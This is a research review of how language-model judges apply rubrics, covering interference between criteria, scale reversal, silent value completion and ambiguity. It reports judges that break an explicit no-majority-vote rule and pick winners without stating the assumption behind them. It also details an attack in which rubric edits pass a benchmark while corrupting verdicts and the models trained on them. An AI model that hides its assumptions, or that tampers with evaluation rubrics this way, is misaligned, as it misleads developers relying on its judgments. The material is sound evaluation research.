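Every verdict follows exactly from the judge's own scores and the weights for that task. But the same pair of scores leads to a 5 for one task and a 1 for the other, so the best a single regression can do is predict 3 every time. Its R² is 0, and adding squared and product terms can't raise it. Feuer and colleagues' appendix defines a version with separate weights for clusters of similar questions, which could handle this case, but their main figures come from regressions that pool all the questions.

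The unexplained share may therefore include legitimate changes in weighting as well as invented standards. It also includes ordinary inconsistency and the effect of reducing a verdict to one of five labels. Missing scores further complicate the comparison, because Feuer and colleagues recorded "no preference" when they couldn't extract a score. This happened with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's scores but 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's in the two settings without reasoning.

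A high R² can also mislead. A judge that picks a winner first and then adjusts its criterion scores to match would get a near-perfect R². The judge in the boiling-water example would too if it let a professional tone raise its accuracy scores.

The gap between 26% and about 90% under the same prompt is still large enough to suggest a real difference between the judges. The result may not apply to today's judges, since all four models date from 2024 or early 2025. The measure also doesn't show whether the weights were reasonable or whether the judge had to add priorities of its own, as in the silent value completion that Pan and colleagues describe.

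### Criteria that rise and fall together

Feuer and colleagues also found that the scores on different criteria were nearly interchangeable, with rank correlations often above 0.93. They call this factor collapse and conclude that the judges could not meaningfully tell the criteria apart.

But some of the correlation would appear even with a perfect judge, because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once and the criteria overlap. The models that wrote the answers ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny 2022 model that probably did badly on almost everything. Correctness includes following the user's instructions on style and formatting, and the definitions of both correctness and conciseness mention that short answers typically score higher.

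Sunkavalli's study offers a better test because it separates real differences in quality from the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression spills over into separate scores. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to estimate the quality of each essay, the strictness of each judge and the difficulty of each competency, then measured the correlations that remained after accounting for these estimates. For the ENEM essays, the average correlation between a judge's competency scores was 0.48 to 0.79 before this adjustment and 0.15 to 0.49 after it.

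Trained human raters show the halo effect too. Human raters and judges scored the same traits on two sets of English essays. On the first set, the judges' median halo effect was 0.19, and the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the judges' median was 0.37, and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. No judge showed a stronger effect than the more affected human rater on either set. Sunkavalli ran this comparison after a less well-matched one had suggested the opposite, and regards the question as unresolved.

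Asking for each competency in a separate call reduced the halo effect in five of the six cheaper judges tested, and the median effect fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

### Why the ranking still looks orderly

Arena-Hard Auto turns thousands of judgments into one ranking by calculating Elo-style ratings, like those used in chess. It reduces each five-point judgment to a win or a loss, counts strong preferences three times as much as weak ones, and finds the ratings that best fit the results. When Feuer and colleagues ran their regression on these ratings, the criteria scores explained 99.8% of the variation, or all of it when the regression included the scores' squares and products. They argue that the ratings impose a consistent order and so hide the uncertainty in the judgments.

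Averaging should produce some of this change, because each rating summarises a model's results on up to 500 questions, so random errors largely cancel out. The near-perfect fit is also less impressive than it looks. Each set in the study had at most 12 models, so if the regression used one Elo rating per model, its 20 terms could fit the ratings perfectly however the judge had behaved.

The 99.8% is therefore poor evidence that a judge followed its rubric. Averaging removes random errors but preserves any that consistently favour the same model. If a judge rewards a friendly tone that the rubric doesn't mention, the friendliest model rises in the ranking, and the table doesn't show why.

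### How one criterion affects another

When a judge works through several criteria in one response, its reasons for the first are already in the context when it writes about the second. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the term rubric interference for what can follow, a verdict on one criterion that changes with the other criteria on the list. An ideal judge M would satisfy

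M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

for a conversation c and any two lists, R and R′, that both contain the criterion r. The researchers tested this by judging a criterion alone and then as part of a list, comparing shorter lists with longer ones, shuffling the order, and adding irrelevant criteria from other conversations.

HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. For 88.7% of the criteria, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict when it judged the criterion alone as when it judged it in a list. All the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations, which is roughly what scattered changes would produce. If each of ten verdicts had an independent 11.3% chance of changing, all ten would match in 30% of conversations.

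The effect grew with the length of the list. On ResearchQA, which uses scores from 0 to 4, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's separate and combined scores rose from 0.20 with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Shuffling the list changed at least one of Qwen3-14B's scores for about three-quarters of the answers.

The written reasons also changed. In one example, when Qwen3-14B scored only an answer's factual support, it gave a 3 out of 5, explaining that the idea was accurate but had no citation. When the list included two other criteria, it lowered that score to 2 and wrote that the answer provided no factual evidence, while its score for comprehension rose from 3 to 4.

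Newer judges show a similar but smaller effect. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three current models judge 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion, first one criterion at a time and later with the whole rubric. They repeated a tenth of the whole-rubric requests to see how many verdicts would change even when the request stayed the same. The last column comes from that repeated sample, so it doesn't exactly equal the difference between the other two columns.

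| Judge | Changed between separate and whole-rubric judging | Changed on a repeat | Change beyond repeat noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 3.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 10.3 points |

These changes rarely made the judges less accurate overall. Of 27 comparisons between a judge's two sets of verdicts, only four showed a clear difference in accuracy. In the two with the largest differences, both on essays by English learners, whole-rubric judging raised accuracy by about 6 points. Separate verdicts are therefore a useful baseline for measuring interference, but they aren't necessarily correct.

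The interference study's remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), trains a judge to match the judgments it makes when it sees each criterion separately. The judge first writes an evaluation that covers the whole list. A slowly updated copy of the judge then reads the analysis of each criterion with only that criterion in its prompt, and calculates how likely each next token is. Training moves the judge's probabilities towards the copy's, so that the judge learns to discuss each criterion as though the others were absent. A second training term, with a weight of 0.4, keeps the verdict and formatting tokens stable. The method needs no human labels and no stronger model.

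SARA made the judges more consistent. On ResearchQA, the share of answers with fully matching scores rose from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B and from 25% to 42% for Qwen3-32B. Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. Training on ResearchQA raised the agreement between Qwen3-14B's separate and combined scores from 72% to 82% on FLASK, a general instruction-following dataset. But the share of fully consistent HealthBench conversations stayed at 36% for Qwen3-32B.

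Greater consistency did not always mean better verdicts. Before training, Qwen3-8B's combined verdicts on HealthBench agreed with GPT-4.1's 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.9% for its separate verdicts. SARA used the separate verdicts as its training target, and agreement for the combined verdicts fell to 73.1%. If GPT-4.1 is a good guide to quality here, training moved the judge towards the worse of its two methods. The other three models' combined verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more after training.

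### Reversing the scale

Many rubrics use 5 for an excellent answer and 1 for a poor one, but the numbers are only labels. German schools, for example, give a 1 for the best work. A judge that follows the written descriptions should be able to use either scale.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the numbers and leaving the criteria and descriptions unchanged. On a scale from 1 to 5, they converted each reversed score s back to 6 − s and checked whether it matched the judge's original score. They also ran the original rubric twice, because judges don't always repeat their own scores. The reversal deficit is

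Δ = A_floor − A_flip

where A_floor is the share of scores that match when the judge repeats the original rubric and A_flip is the share that match after the reversal. Results for four judges on SummEval, a dataset of news summaries, show why the repeat is necessary:

| Judge | Match after reversal | Match on a repeat | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.9% | 80.6% | 2.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 86.2% | 4.2 points |
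| Gemma-4-31B | 80.8% | 97.7% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 90.1% | 24.9 points |

The reversal accounts for far more of Gemma-4-31B's disagreement than of GPT-5.4's, because Gemma nearly always repeats its scores under the original rubric but looks only about as reliable as GPT-5.4 after the reversal.

Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks. The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 judge-benchmark combinations and zero in the other. It exceeded 2 points, their threshold for practical importance, in 30 combinations, and in 25 of those the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above zero.

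On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their largest deficit on coherence or relevance and their smallest on consistency, which asks whether the summary's claims match the article. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges rely less on the usual meaning of the numbers when they can check a criterion against another text. One exception is that safety was among the most affected categories on another benchmark, even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

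When a high number means a good answer, a judge can get the right score by following the description or from habit. Reversing the scale puts the two in conflict, which the ordinary rubrics of Murugadoss and colleagues did not do. The deficits suggest that judges sometimes follow habit instead of the description, but they don't show that the same judges' scores are wrong on an ordinary scale, where the two agree.

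To reduce the effect, Kim and colleagues averaged each original score with the converted score from the reversed scale. This improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, though the gains were small and the method takes twice as many judge calls. Averaging also produces fewer ties, which could explain some of the higher accuracy they found when using the scores to choose between two answers.

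### Predicting the verdict without the answer

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a judge's HealthBench verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the answer or the conversation. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, and the answers came from four other models. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives passes and failures equal weight, was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The criterion alone shouldn't reveal the verdict if the verdict depends on how well the answer meets that criterion.

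Even a perfect judge's verdicts could be predictable from the wording of the criteria. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and a teacher could guess that more students will forget a drug's exact dose than will forget to recommend seeing a doctor. HealthBench also includes criteria that describe faults, such as being too wordy, and an answer "meets" one of these only if it has the fault. When most answers don't have the fault, the criterion's wording is enough to predict the verdict.

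Bagaria and colleagues also tested whether the judge responded to changes in the answer, because difficulty could explain their result. For each of 493 criteria, a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer to meet the criterion and one to violate it.

| Judge's verdicts on the pair | Share |
|---|---|
| Passed the good answer and failed the bad one | 37.7% |
| Passed both | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 22.7% |
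| Failed the good answer and passed the bad one | 17.8% |

If Mistral wrote the answers as intended, about 60% of the judge's individual verdicts were correct, 10 points better than guessing. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but acknowledge that badly constructed answers or ambiguous criteria could have caused some of the errors. The result is still stronger evidence of a problem than the classifier's accuracy, because the criterion and its difficulty are the same for both answers in a pair.

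In another test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the answer the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. In nearly all the other cases, the judge failed the answer under both versions. Some of those verdicts may be correct, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its apparent opposite. For example, an answer that gives no dose states neither the right dose nor a wrong one.

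## What does a judge do when the rubric does not settle the answer?

A rubric can leave the winner open even when the judge applies every criterion correctly. Pan and colleagues describe silent value completion, in which the judge picks a winner anyway without stating the assumption it added.

### Two answers, two possible winners

In Pan and colleagues' example, someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A names two options, walking and taking the bus, and mentions that walking is free. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four pass/fail criteria, each scored 1 or 0, with no fixed weights.

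| Criterion | A | B | One possible weighting | Another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Picks one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total for A and B | | | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.70 |

Both weightings fit the rubric, but they produce opposite winners. In general, let x_k be A's score minus B's score on criterion k, and let w_k be that criterion's weight, so that A's lead is Σ w_k x_k. The rubric supports a verdict for A only if this lead is positive under every permitted weighting, and a verdict for B only if it is negative under every one. Here the lead is 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.40 with the weights in the first column and −0.40 with those in the second, so the rubric supports neither verdict.

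A rubric that fixes the weights leaves only one weighting to check. If the rubric implies only that every criterion counts for something, it settles the answer in A's favor only when A is at least as good as B on every criterion and better on at least one (strict Pareto dominance). Weighting the criteria equally would be a further assumption, and in this example it would produce a tie.

### What judges do with a conflict

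Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, from simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. A program checks each answer on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word. In one pair, both answers correctly say that 66 is larger than 11, but only the first includes both required supporting facts and only the second stays within the word limit.

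The main test left out the candidates' answers, so misreading them could not explain the results. Judges saw only a list showing which candidate had won each criterion. They were told to name a winner if one candidate was ahead on some criteria and behind on none, and to return "underdetermined" if the criteria conflicted. They were not allowed to use weights, priorities or majority voting. Six open models, with reasoning switched off where they had it, gave the right answer in all 2,566 cases with a clear winner and all 289 with identical scores, but they also named winners in many of the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted.

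| Judge | Named a winner | Named the same winner after the candidates swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8% | 0% |

Much of the 81% comes from position bias. In 766 conflicts, GLM-4-9B chose whichever candidate came first, both before and after the swap. Cases where a judge picked the same candidate before and after the swap are better evidence that it added a standard. The six judges did this in 577 conflicts, always choosing the candidate that had won more criteria, although the prompt had forbidden that majority rule. None of these cases came from the 518 conflicts in which the two candidates had won the same number of criteria.

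Strictly speaking, these judges broke a rule instead of filling a gap, because the prompt had told them what to do in a conflict. Pan and colleagues also tried an ordinary prompt that showed the answers, asked which was better overall, and allowed a tie. With that prompt, all six judges named a winner in 97% to 100% of the 849 conflicts tested. But the judges had to output a single label, so they could not have stated an assumption even if they had knowingly made one.

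Reasoning almost eliminated the rule-breaking. Pan and colleagues tested three models on every possible combination of results on the five criteria, in several formats. When the criteria conflicted, the models named a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 judgments with reasoning switched off, but only twice with it switched on. In one of those two cases, Qwen3-8B missed a criterion that B had won. In the other, EXAONE identified a conflict of four criteria to one but still named the response that had won four.

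A language-model judge can follow a stated rule more easily than it can detect that a rule is missing. GPT-6.1-sol, a more capable reasoning model, read the actual answers for 200 conflicts, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. When the prompt left the trade-off open, it named one in 176 of the 400 judgments, although its own scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of those 176 judgments (29.8% of all 400), it did not state the assumption behind its choice.

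The prompt allowed an explanation but didn't demand one, and 52 of those 119 responses contained only scores and a verdict. Asking the judge to state its assumption might therefore remove some of the silence. It would not change how GPT-6.1-sol chose its winners, which depended heavily on the count of criteria:

| Criteria won by each candidate | Judgments | Named a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 148 | 5.4% |
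| 2 and 2 | 24 | 8.3% |
| 2 and 1 | 156 | 66.0% |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 83.3% |
| 3 and 1 | 42 | 83.3% |
| 4 and 1 | 24 | 95.8% |

Whenever one candidate won more criteria than the other and GPT-6.1-sol named a winner, it chose the candidate that had won more. This majority rule rewards a wrong answer for being neat if the answer loses on correctness but wins on four criteria about presentation, though many people would accept a four-to-one verdict in general. The judge's schematic adherence can still be high in such a case.

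### Why agreement with people is not enough

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human preferences. The MultiPref dataset shows why this check can't establish that a rubric supports a verdict. Four people compared each pair of chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave an overall preference. Pan and colleagues found 23 pairs on which all four people agreed about every criterion but the criteria favored different answers. On seven of these pairs, people still preferred opposite answers overall. On four of those seven, even people who had given the same strength of preference on every criterion preferred opposite answers.

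Those people agreed about the answers but disagreed about what mattered more. A judge could pick either answer and agree with someone, but the three criteria would not justify its choice. A high agreement rate may mean only that the judge has guessed which trade-off its human raters prefer. If a judge always chose the fuller answer about getting to campus and the raters liked full answers, they would agree perfectly. If another company then used the same judge and rubric for a text-message service, the judge might keep choosing the fuller answer, and the earlier test would not have revealed this problem.

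A verdict can also follow from the rubric and still disagree with the person it is meant to represent. Pan and colleagues showed this without a language model by applying the strict Pareto rule to the human scores in MultiPref. When the rule used a person's own scores, its winner contradicted that person's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). When it used the average scores of the other three people, the number rose to 780 (28.8%). Averaging did not cause the increase, since using just one other person's scores gave 29.9% on a slightly smaller set. People often disagree about how helpful or truthful an answer is, and no rule for combining scores can remove that disagreement.

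Language-model judges had the same difficulty. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments on the 23 conflict pairs, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. Each verdict followed from the judge's own scores, but those scores showed a clear winner where four people had all seen a conflict. The judges may have assessed the answers differently in good faith, but a judge that shaded one score to favour its preferred answer would produce the same scores and verdicts.

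GPT-6.1-sol stated its assumptions more often on these chatbot answers than on TradeoffBench. When the prompt left the trade-off unspecified, it named a winner in 36 of the 37 conflicts it reported across 73 MultiPref pairs, and it stated its assumption in 29 of them. On TradeoffBench, it stated its assumption for only 52 of 176 winners. The artificial tasks may give a judge less to explain, so the 29.8% is a poor guide to how often silent completion happens in practice.

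### Filling the gap openly

Pan and colleagues propose identified-first evaluation. The evaluator works out which verdicts the rubric supports, records any assumption added to decide the remaining cases, and checks separately how often each group of verdicts matches the intended human rater's. Once the criteria have scores, an ordinary program can do the arithmetic.

The researchers tried this on the human scores in HUMAINE, a dataset of 30,425 comparisons between chatbots on four criteria. The strict Pareto rule decided 78.0% of the comparisons. Among the decided comparisons where the rater had an overall preference, it contradicted that preference 0.9% of the time. The researchers then added a stated assumption that each criterion carries between 20% and 40% of the weight. If three criteria favour A and one favours B, B's criterion carries at most 40% of the weight and the other three carry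 at least 60%, so A wins by at least 20 percentage points under every permitted weighting. This decided another 756 comparisons, with a disagreement rate of 3.9%.

A different assumption would protect safety by letting the criterion covering trust, ethics and safety carry up to 55% of the weight. The other three criteria could then total as little as 45%. A candidate that wins those three but loses on safety might trail by 0.10, so the rule names no winner. This happened in 238 of the 756 comparisons. Because the assumption is stated, the developer can see which verdicts depend on how much safety may count, and critics can challenge the assumption directly. The assumption may still be wrong, and the 3.9% disagreement rate shows why the added verdicts need their own check.

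### Every rubric needs interpretation

Missing weights are easier to handle than ambiguous wording, because a program can test every permitted combination of weights, but there is no comparable list of the meanings a criterion permits. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusions and gave the relevant legal analysis but never named the section of the law. Three human examiners using the same rubric gave it 1, 7 and 8. Three language-model judges all treated the reasoning as acceptable but not good, and their scores fell between the human extremes, closer to the two generous examiners. The examiners and the judges all had to interpret the rubric before applying it, and the judges' agreement with one another doesn't prove that they interpreted it correctly.

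*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model picks one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the people who would normally argue about it. This covers two kinds of uncertainty. The first is which meaning applies. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a rubric can settle this with a definition. The second is where a meaning's boundary lies. Even a rubric that specifies emotional harm leaves borderline cases, because emotional harm has no sharp boundary.

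Their main worry is that a judge's verdict looks like a neutral application of the rubric. If a manager asks for the most "qualified" applicant, the model may favour productivity over teamwork and return a name as though the question had a factual answer. The manager, who might have chosen differently, never learns that the model made a choice.

Human examiners and managers also have to interpret ambiguous terms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ because they apply their interpretations at great scale, people tend to treat their output as final, and there is usually no identifiable decision-maker to question or procedure for appeal. They also do not think agreement between models would solve the problem. They cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which several judge models applied principles from Anthropic's constitution for its models and disagreed on 85% of scenarios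 about what benefits humanity. He and colleagues proposed tightening the rules or restricting how models interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that the disagreement reflects reasonable moral differences, which unanimous judges would only conceal.

The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often these harms occur. Its argument is also weaker when someone with authority over a rubric has deliberately chosen one meaning. For example, an exam board is entitled to decide what counts as good legal reasoning, and judges that apply its definition consistently help it treat candidates equally. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model must often pick one reading to be useful.

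A judge that fills a gap in the rubric is at fault when another permissible reading would change the verdict and the judge presents its own reading as though the rubric required it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that looks for cases where the choice of reading affects the verdict by running a judge on several paraphrases of the same policy. When the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who wrote the policy, who can decide what they meant. This method can miss a case if the judge prefers the same reading under every paraphrase.

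### When a judge reads too literally

A judge can also err by adding too little to the rubric. Human raters often share unwritten conventions, and a judge given only the written criteria may apply a different standard. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest this explanation for errors that their judges had in common.

The clearest case is ELLIPSE, a set of essays by school students learning English. Trained raters gave essays one of the top two of five levels 36.3% of the time, but Jev and three language-model judges did so at most 4.2% of the time. The judges' scores exactly matched the human scores only 13% to 30% of the time, whereas two human raters matched each other 51% of the time. Raising every judge's scores by one level would have increased exact matches to between 47% and 60%, so the judges' errors came largely from scoring too strictly.

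The grammar criterion distinguishes "some errors" from "many" and "minimal" ones. A rater who has learned to score such essays knows how many errors are typical for these students, but the judges had only the criterion's wording. The version Rao and Callison-Burch gave them also included a note that level 5 meant "native-like facility", which may have encouraged them to compare the students with native speakers.

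Another comparison uses two sets of dialogue replies, rated on an identically worded three-level criterion for how engaging a reply is. In the first set, raters gave the top level in 59% of ratings, and the judges averaged 0.73 to 1.03 levels lower than the raters. In the second, raters gave the top level in 35% of ratings, and the gap was 0.01 to 0.31 levels. Raters may have compared each reply with others in the same set, which isn't part of the written criterion.

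Reading the rubric literally sometimes produces the more defensible verdict. One criterion asks whether a dialogue reply makes good use of a supplied fact. In 18 cases no fact was supplied, and the raters marked the criterion as met every time, perhaps because nothing was wrong with the reply. Each language-model judge marked it as unmet in 12 or 13 of those cases, which fits the wording better. In another case, two of three raters gave the top factuality level to an answer that claimed an SD card needs no power supply. That level requires complete accuracy, and none of the judges awarded it.

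Rao and Callison-Burch call their account exploratory because they identified the possible conventions by looking at the judges' errors. Shared training data or a general reluctance to give top scores could produce similar results. Perplexity's Decider, an open model that returns probabilities instead of written reasons, also complicates their account. Given the same ELLIPSE criteria, it matched 51.0% of the human scores in one configuration, and its published list of training sources does not mention the ELLIPSE essays. The written criteria can therefore be enough for some models, though nobody has yet explained why.

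A rubric's purpose matters as well as its text. If an exam board wants essays judged against those of other learners, a judge that compares them with native speakers' essays can follow the rubric's wording exactly and still apply the wrong standard. The board could fix this by stating the intended comparison in the rubric or supplying scored examples. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) treats a mismatch with the human scoring scale as a recurring failure, separate from errors in carrying out the rubric.

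### Judges that write their own criteria

Some developers avoid the problem of an incomplete rubric by asking the judge to write one. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested whether models apply such rubrics consistently. In its framework, GER-Eval, a model receives a description of a task, sometimes with examples, and writes criteria with definitions and scales. It then scores a set of texts twice, once with only the rubric and once with some scored examples added. The models also scored the texts with human-written rubrics. The figures below are averages for the five models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

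| Texts | Agreement between the two scorings, model's own rubric | The same, human rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 76% | 85% |
| Assistant answers | 75% | 78% |
| News summaries | 63% | 60% |
| Biomedical summaries | 64% | 60% |

Siro and colleagues conclude that models understand their own rubrics better than human ones. These averages give that conclusion little support, since the models were about as consistent with both kinds of rubric. The comparison is rough because the rubrics can use different scales, and an agreement rate depends partly on how many scores a scale allows.

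Rubrics written by one model also worked unevenly for others. When several models scored dialogue replies with a rubric by GPT-4o or Llama, their reliability (where 1 means perfect agreement) ranged from 0.40 to 0.81 depending on the criterion. On biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 for every criterion. Siro and colleagues suggest that each model has its own "evaluation dialect". The subject may be as much a cause as the rubrics, because the models' scores for those summaries also had correlations of only 0.30 or less with expert scores when the models used human rubrics. All five models are now old, and newer ones may know the field better.

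A judge can also write new criteria for every case. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a model that supplies rewards for reinforcement learning. It reads a question and the candidate answers, writes principles for judging them, and then writes a critique and scores. In a preliminary test on difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was 76.1% accurate without principles and 75.9% accurate with principles it wrote itself. Gemma-2-27B, a smaller model, improved from 59.1% to 64.0%. Self-written principles helped neither model on a set of instruction-following questions.

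Filtering the principles raised the chat results to 77.8% for GPT-4o and 68.0% for Gemma. But the filter kept principles that had led to the correct verdict, so it needed the answers in advance. The gain shows that good principles can help, but not that a model can recognise them unaided. Training then rewards DeepSeek-GRM when its scores pick the labelled best answer, whether or not a person would endorse the principle that led to those scores.

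DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same answers several times, with new principles each time, and add up the scores. This reduces the influence of any one badly chosen principle, but a single reward may then rest on dozens of different rubrics. A developer who wants to know what the judge valued has to examine all of them. A language model could help. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) provides a prompt for extracting the principles in a reward model's reasoning, including preferences that appear only in how it compares answers.

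If the developer asks a judge to choose its own criteria, the judge may include professional tone, but it should then apply that criterion to every answer it compares. This is different from overriding a supplied rubric, because the developer has let the judge choose. In the boiling-water example, the judge that rewarded a professional tone overrode its rubric. The other judge's rubric gave no weights, so it filled the gap by counting the criteria equally, and it should have said so.

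GER-Eval's judges write their rubric before they see the answers they will score, so those answers can't affect it. DeepSeek-GRM writes its principles after reading the candidate answers, so it can adapt the principles to the case, but a candidate answer could then influence the standard as well as the score.

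## What happens when the rubric itself is edited?

Most rubrics change over time. Developers reword a criterion that judges keep misreading, add one after a bad answer gets through, or ask a language model to tidy up the whole document. They then usually check the new version on a benchmark with human labels. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing rubrics, treats the same judge model with two different rubrics as two evaluators. By that reasoning, every edit creates a new evaluator, and the benchmark tests it only on the kinds of cases in the benchmark.

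### Edits that pass the benchmark

Ding and colleagues showed that an edit can pass this check and still do damage elsewhere, which they call rubric-induced preference drift. Let Agr(R, D) be the share of pairs in dataset D for which a judge using rubric R picks the same winner as the human labels. Changing R to R′ causes drift if

Agr(R′, benchmark) ≥ Agr(R, benchmark) − ε  and  Agr(R′, target) < Agr(R, target) − τ

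The target is the data the judge will work on after the check, ε is a small tolerance, and τ is the loss that counts as drift.

In the threat model, the attacker can edit the rubric but not the judge model, the questions or the answers. The attacker also needs labelled examples from the target. The experiments used 2,000 labelled pairs from each dataset to search for edits, half to develop them and half to choose between them, and another 1,000 for the final test. A developer who checked the new rubric on the same target labels would notice the damage, so the attack depends on nobody running that check.

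The search starts from an ordinary rubric. In each round, the language model DeepSeek-V3 receives cases that the judge supposedly got wrong and rewrites the rubric to prevent such mistakes. The benchmark cases are real mistakes, but the target cases are correct judgments presented as mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 is not told this, so its rewrites read like ordinary improvements. From up to 30 candidates, the search keeps the rubrics that do at least as well as the original on the benchmark's validation pairs, then picks the one that does worst on the target's validation pairs.

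The table gives the accuracy of the judge Qwen3-14B on the final test pairs. The first two rows cover helpfulness and the last two cover harmlessness. The last column is a control, which gives the judge's accuracy with rubrics that Ding and colleagues refined only to do well on the benchmark.

| Benchmark and target | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy, control |
|---|---|---|---|
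| UltraFeedback, real-world Chatbot Arena questions | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 60.4% |
| UltraFeedback, creative Chatbot Arena questions | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | 58.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | 85.0% |
| Anthropic hh-rlhf, PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 65.1% |

The 27.9% loss in the paper's headline result is a drop of 27.9 percentage points on RMB, which left the judge only slightly better than chance. Most of that drop came from the deliberate search. With the control rubrics, the judge lost between 1 and 5 points on three targets and gained 2 on RMB. Even those losses may overstate what happens by accident because, according to the appendix, every method chose its final rubric by how badly it did on the target.

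The drift also carried over to other judges. Although the search had used only Qwen3-14B, the rubric that reduced accuracy on RMB also lowered Gemma-3-27B's accuracy there by 21.7 points and DeepSeek-V3's by 18.8.

In blind comparisons, two language models and human evaluators generally preferred the edited rubrics to the originals. The edits preserved the criteria less faithfully than Ding and colleagues describe. The original harmlessness rubric gave credit for directing users to safer alternatives. Under the edited rubric for RMB, responding to a harmful request by offering legal alternatives, or even by explaining why the request is wrong, counts as less safe than a plain refusal. A reviewer who compared the two versions line by line could have spotted this change.

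One published example compares two answers to the question "Do you cheat when playing games?" One says no and explains that cheating is unfair to others, and the other just says no. The human label and the original rubric favour the first answer, but a judge using an edited rubric chose the second because it engaged less with the premise.

### Why the average stays level

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, so it can stay the same while many individual verdicts change. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 pairs compare a detailed answer with a brief one. The judge always picks the detailed answer under the original rubric and the brief one under the edited rubric. People who labelled the benchmark preferred the detailed answer in 10 of the 20 pairs, so the judge gets 10 right with either rubric, and its accuracy stays the same although a fifth of its verdicts have changed.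 On the target data, people preferred the detailed answer in 16 of the 20 pairs, so the edit reduces the judge's correct verdicts on those pairs from 16 to 4 and its overall accuracy by 12 percentage points.

A larger benchmark of the same kind wouldn't help, because the gains and losses would still cancel out. Comparing the verdicts pair by pair would show 20 changes, all in the same direction. This comparison needs no human labels, so a developer can also run it on unlabelled cases from the target. Running the original rubric twice would show how many verdicts to expect to change without an edit.

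Ding and colleagues tried three common safeguards. On RMB, adding correctly judged examples to the prompt cut the loss only from 27.9 to 25.3 points, and a majority vote of three judge models cut it to 25.7. Voting can remove one model's peculiarities, but all three judges used the same rubric. The third safeguard, requiring the edited rubric to also do well on a second benchmark, cut the loss on real-world questions from 9.5 to 4.3 points but did not reduce it on RMB, where the damaging rubric outscored the original on both benchmarks.

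### Models trained on the new labels

To see whether the drift would spread to policies trained on the judge's labels, Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 pairs from each dataset with the original rubric and again with an edited one. They trained policies on each set of labels with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the policies' answers. A win rate of 50% for the edited-rubric policy would mean the two were evenly matched.

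| Training and test data | Real-world questions | Harmlessness, tested on PKU-SafeRLHF as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Benchmark only | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Trained on both, tested on the target | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| Trained on both, tested on the benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |

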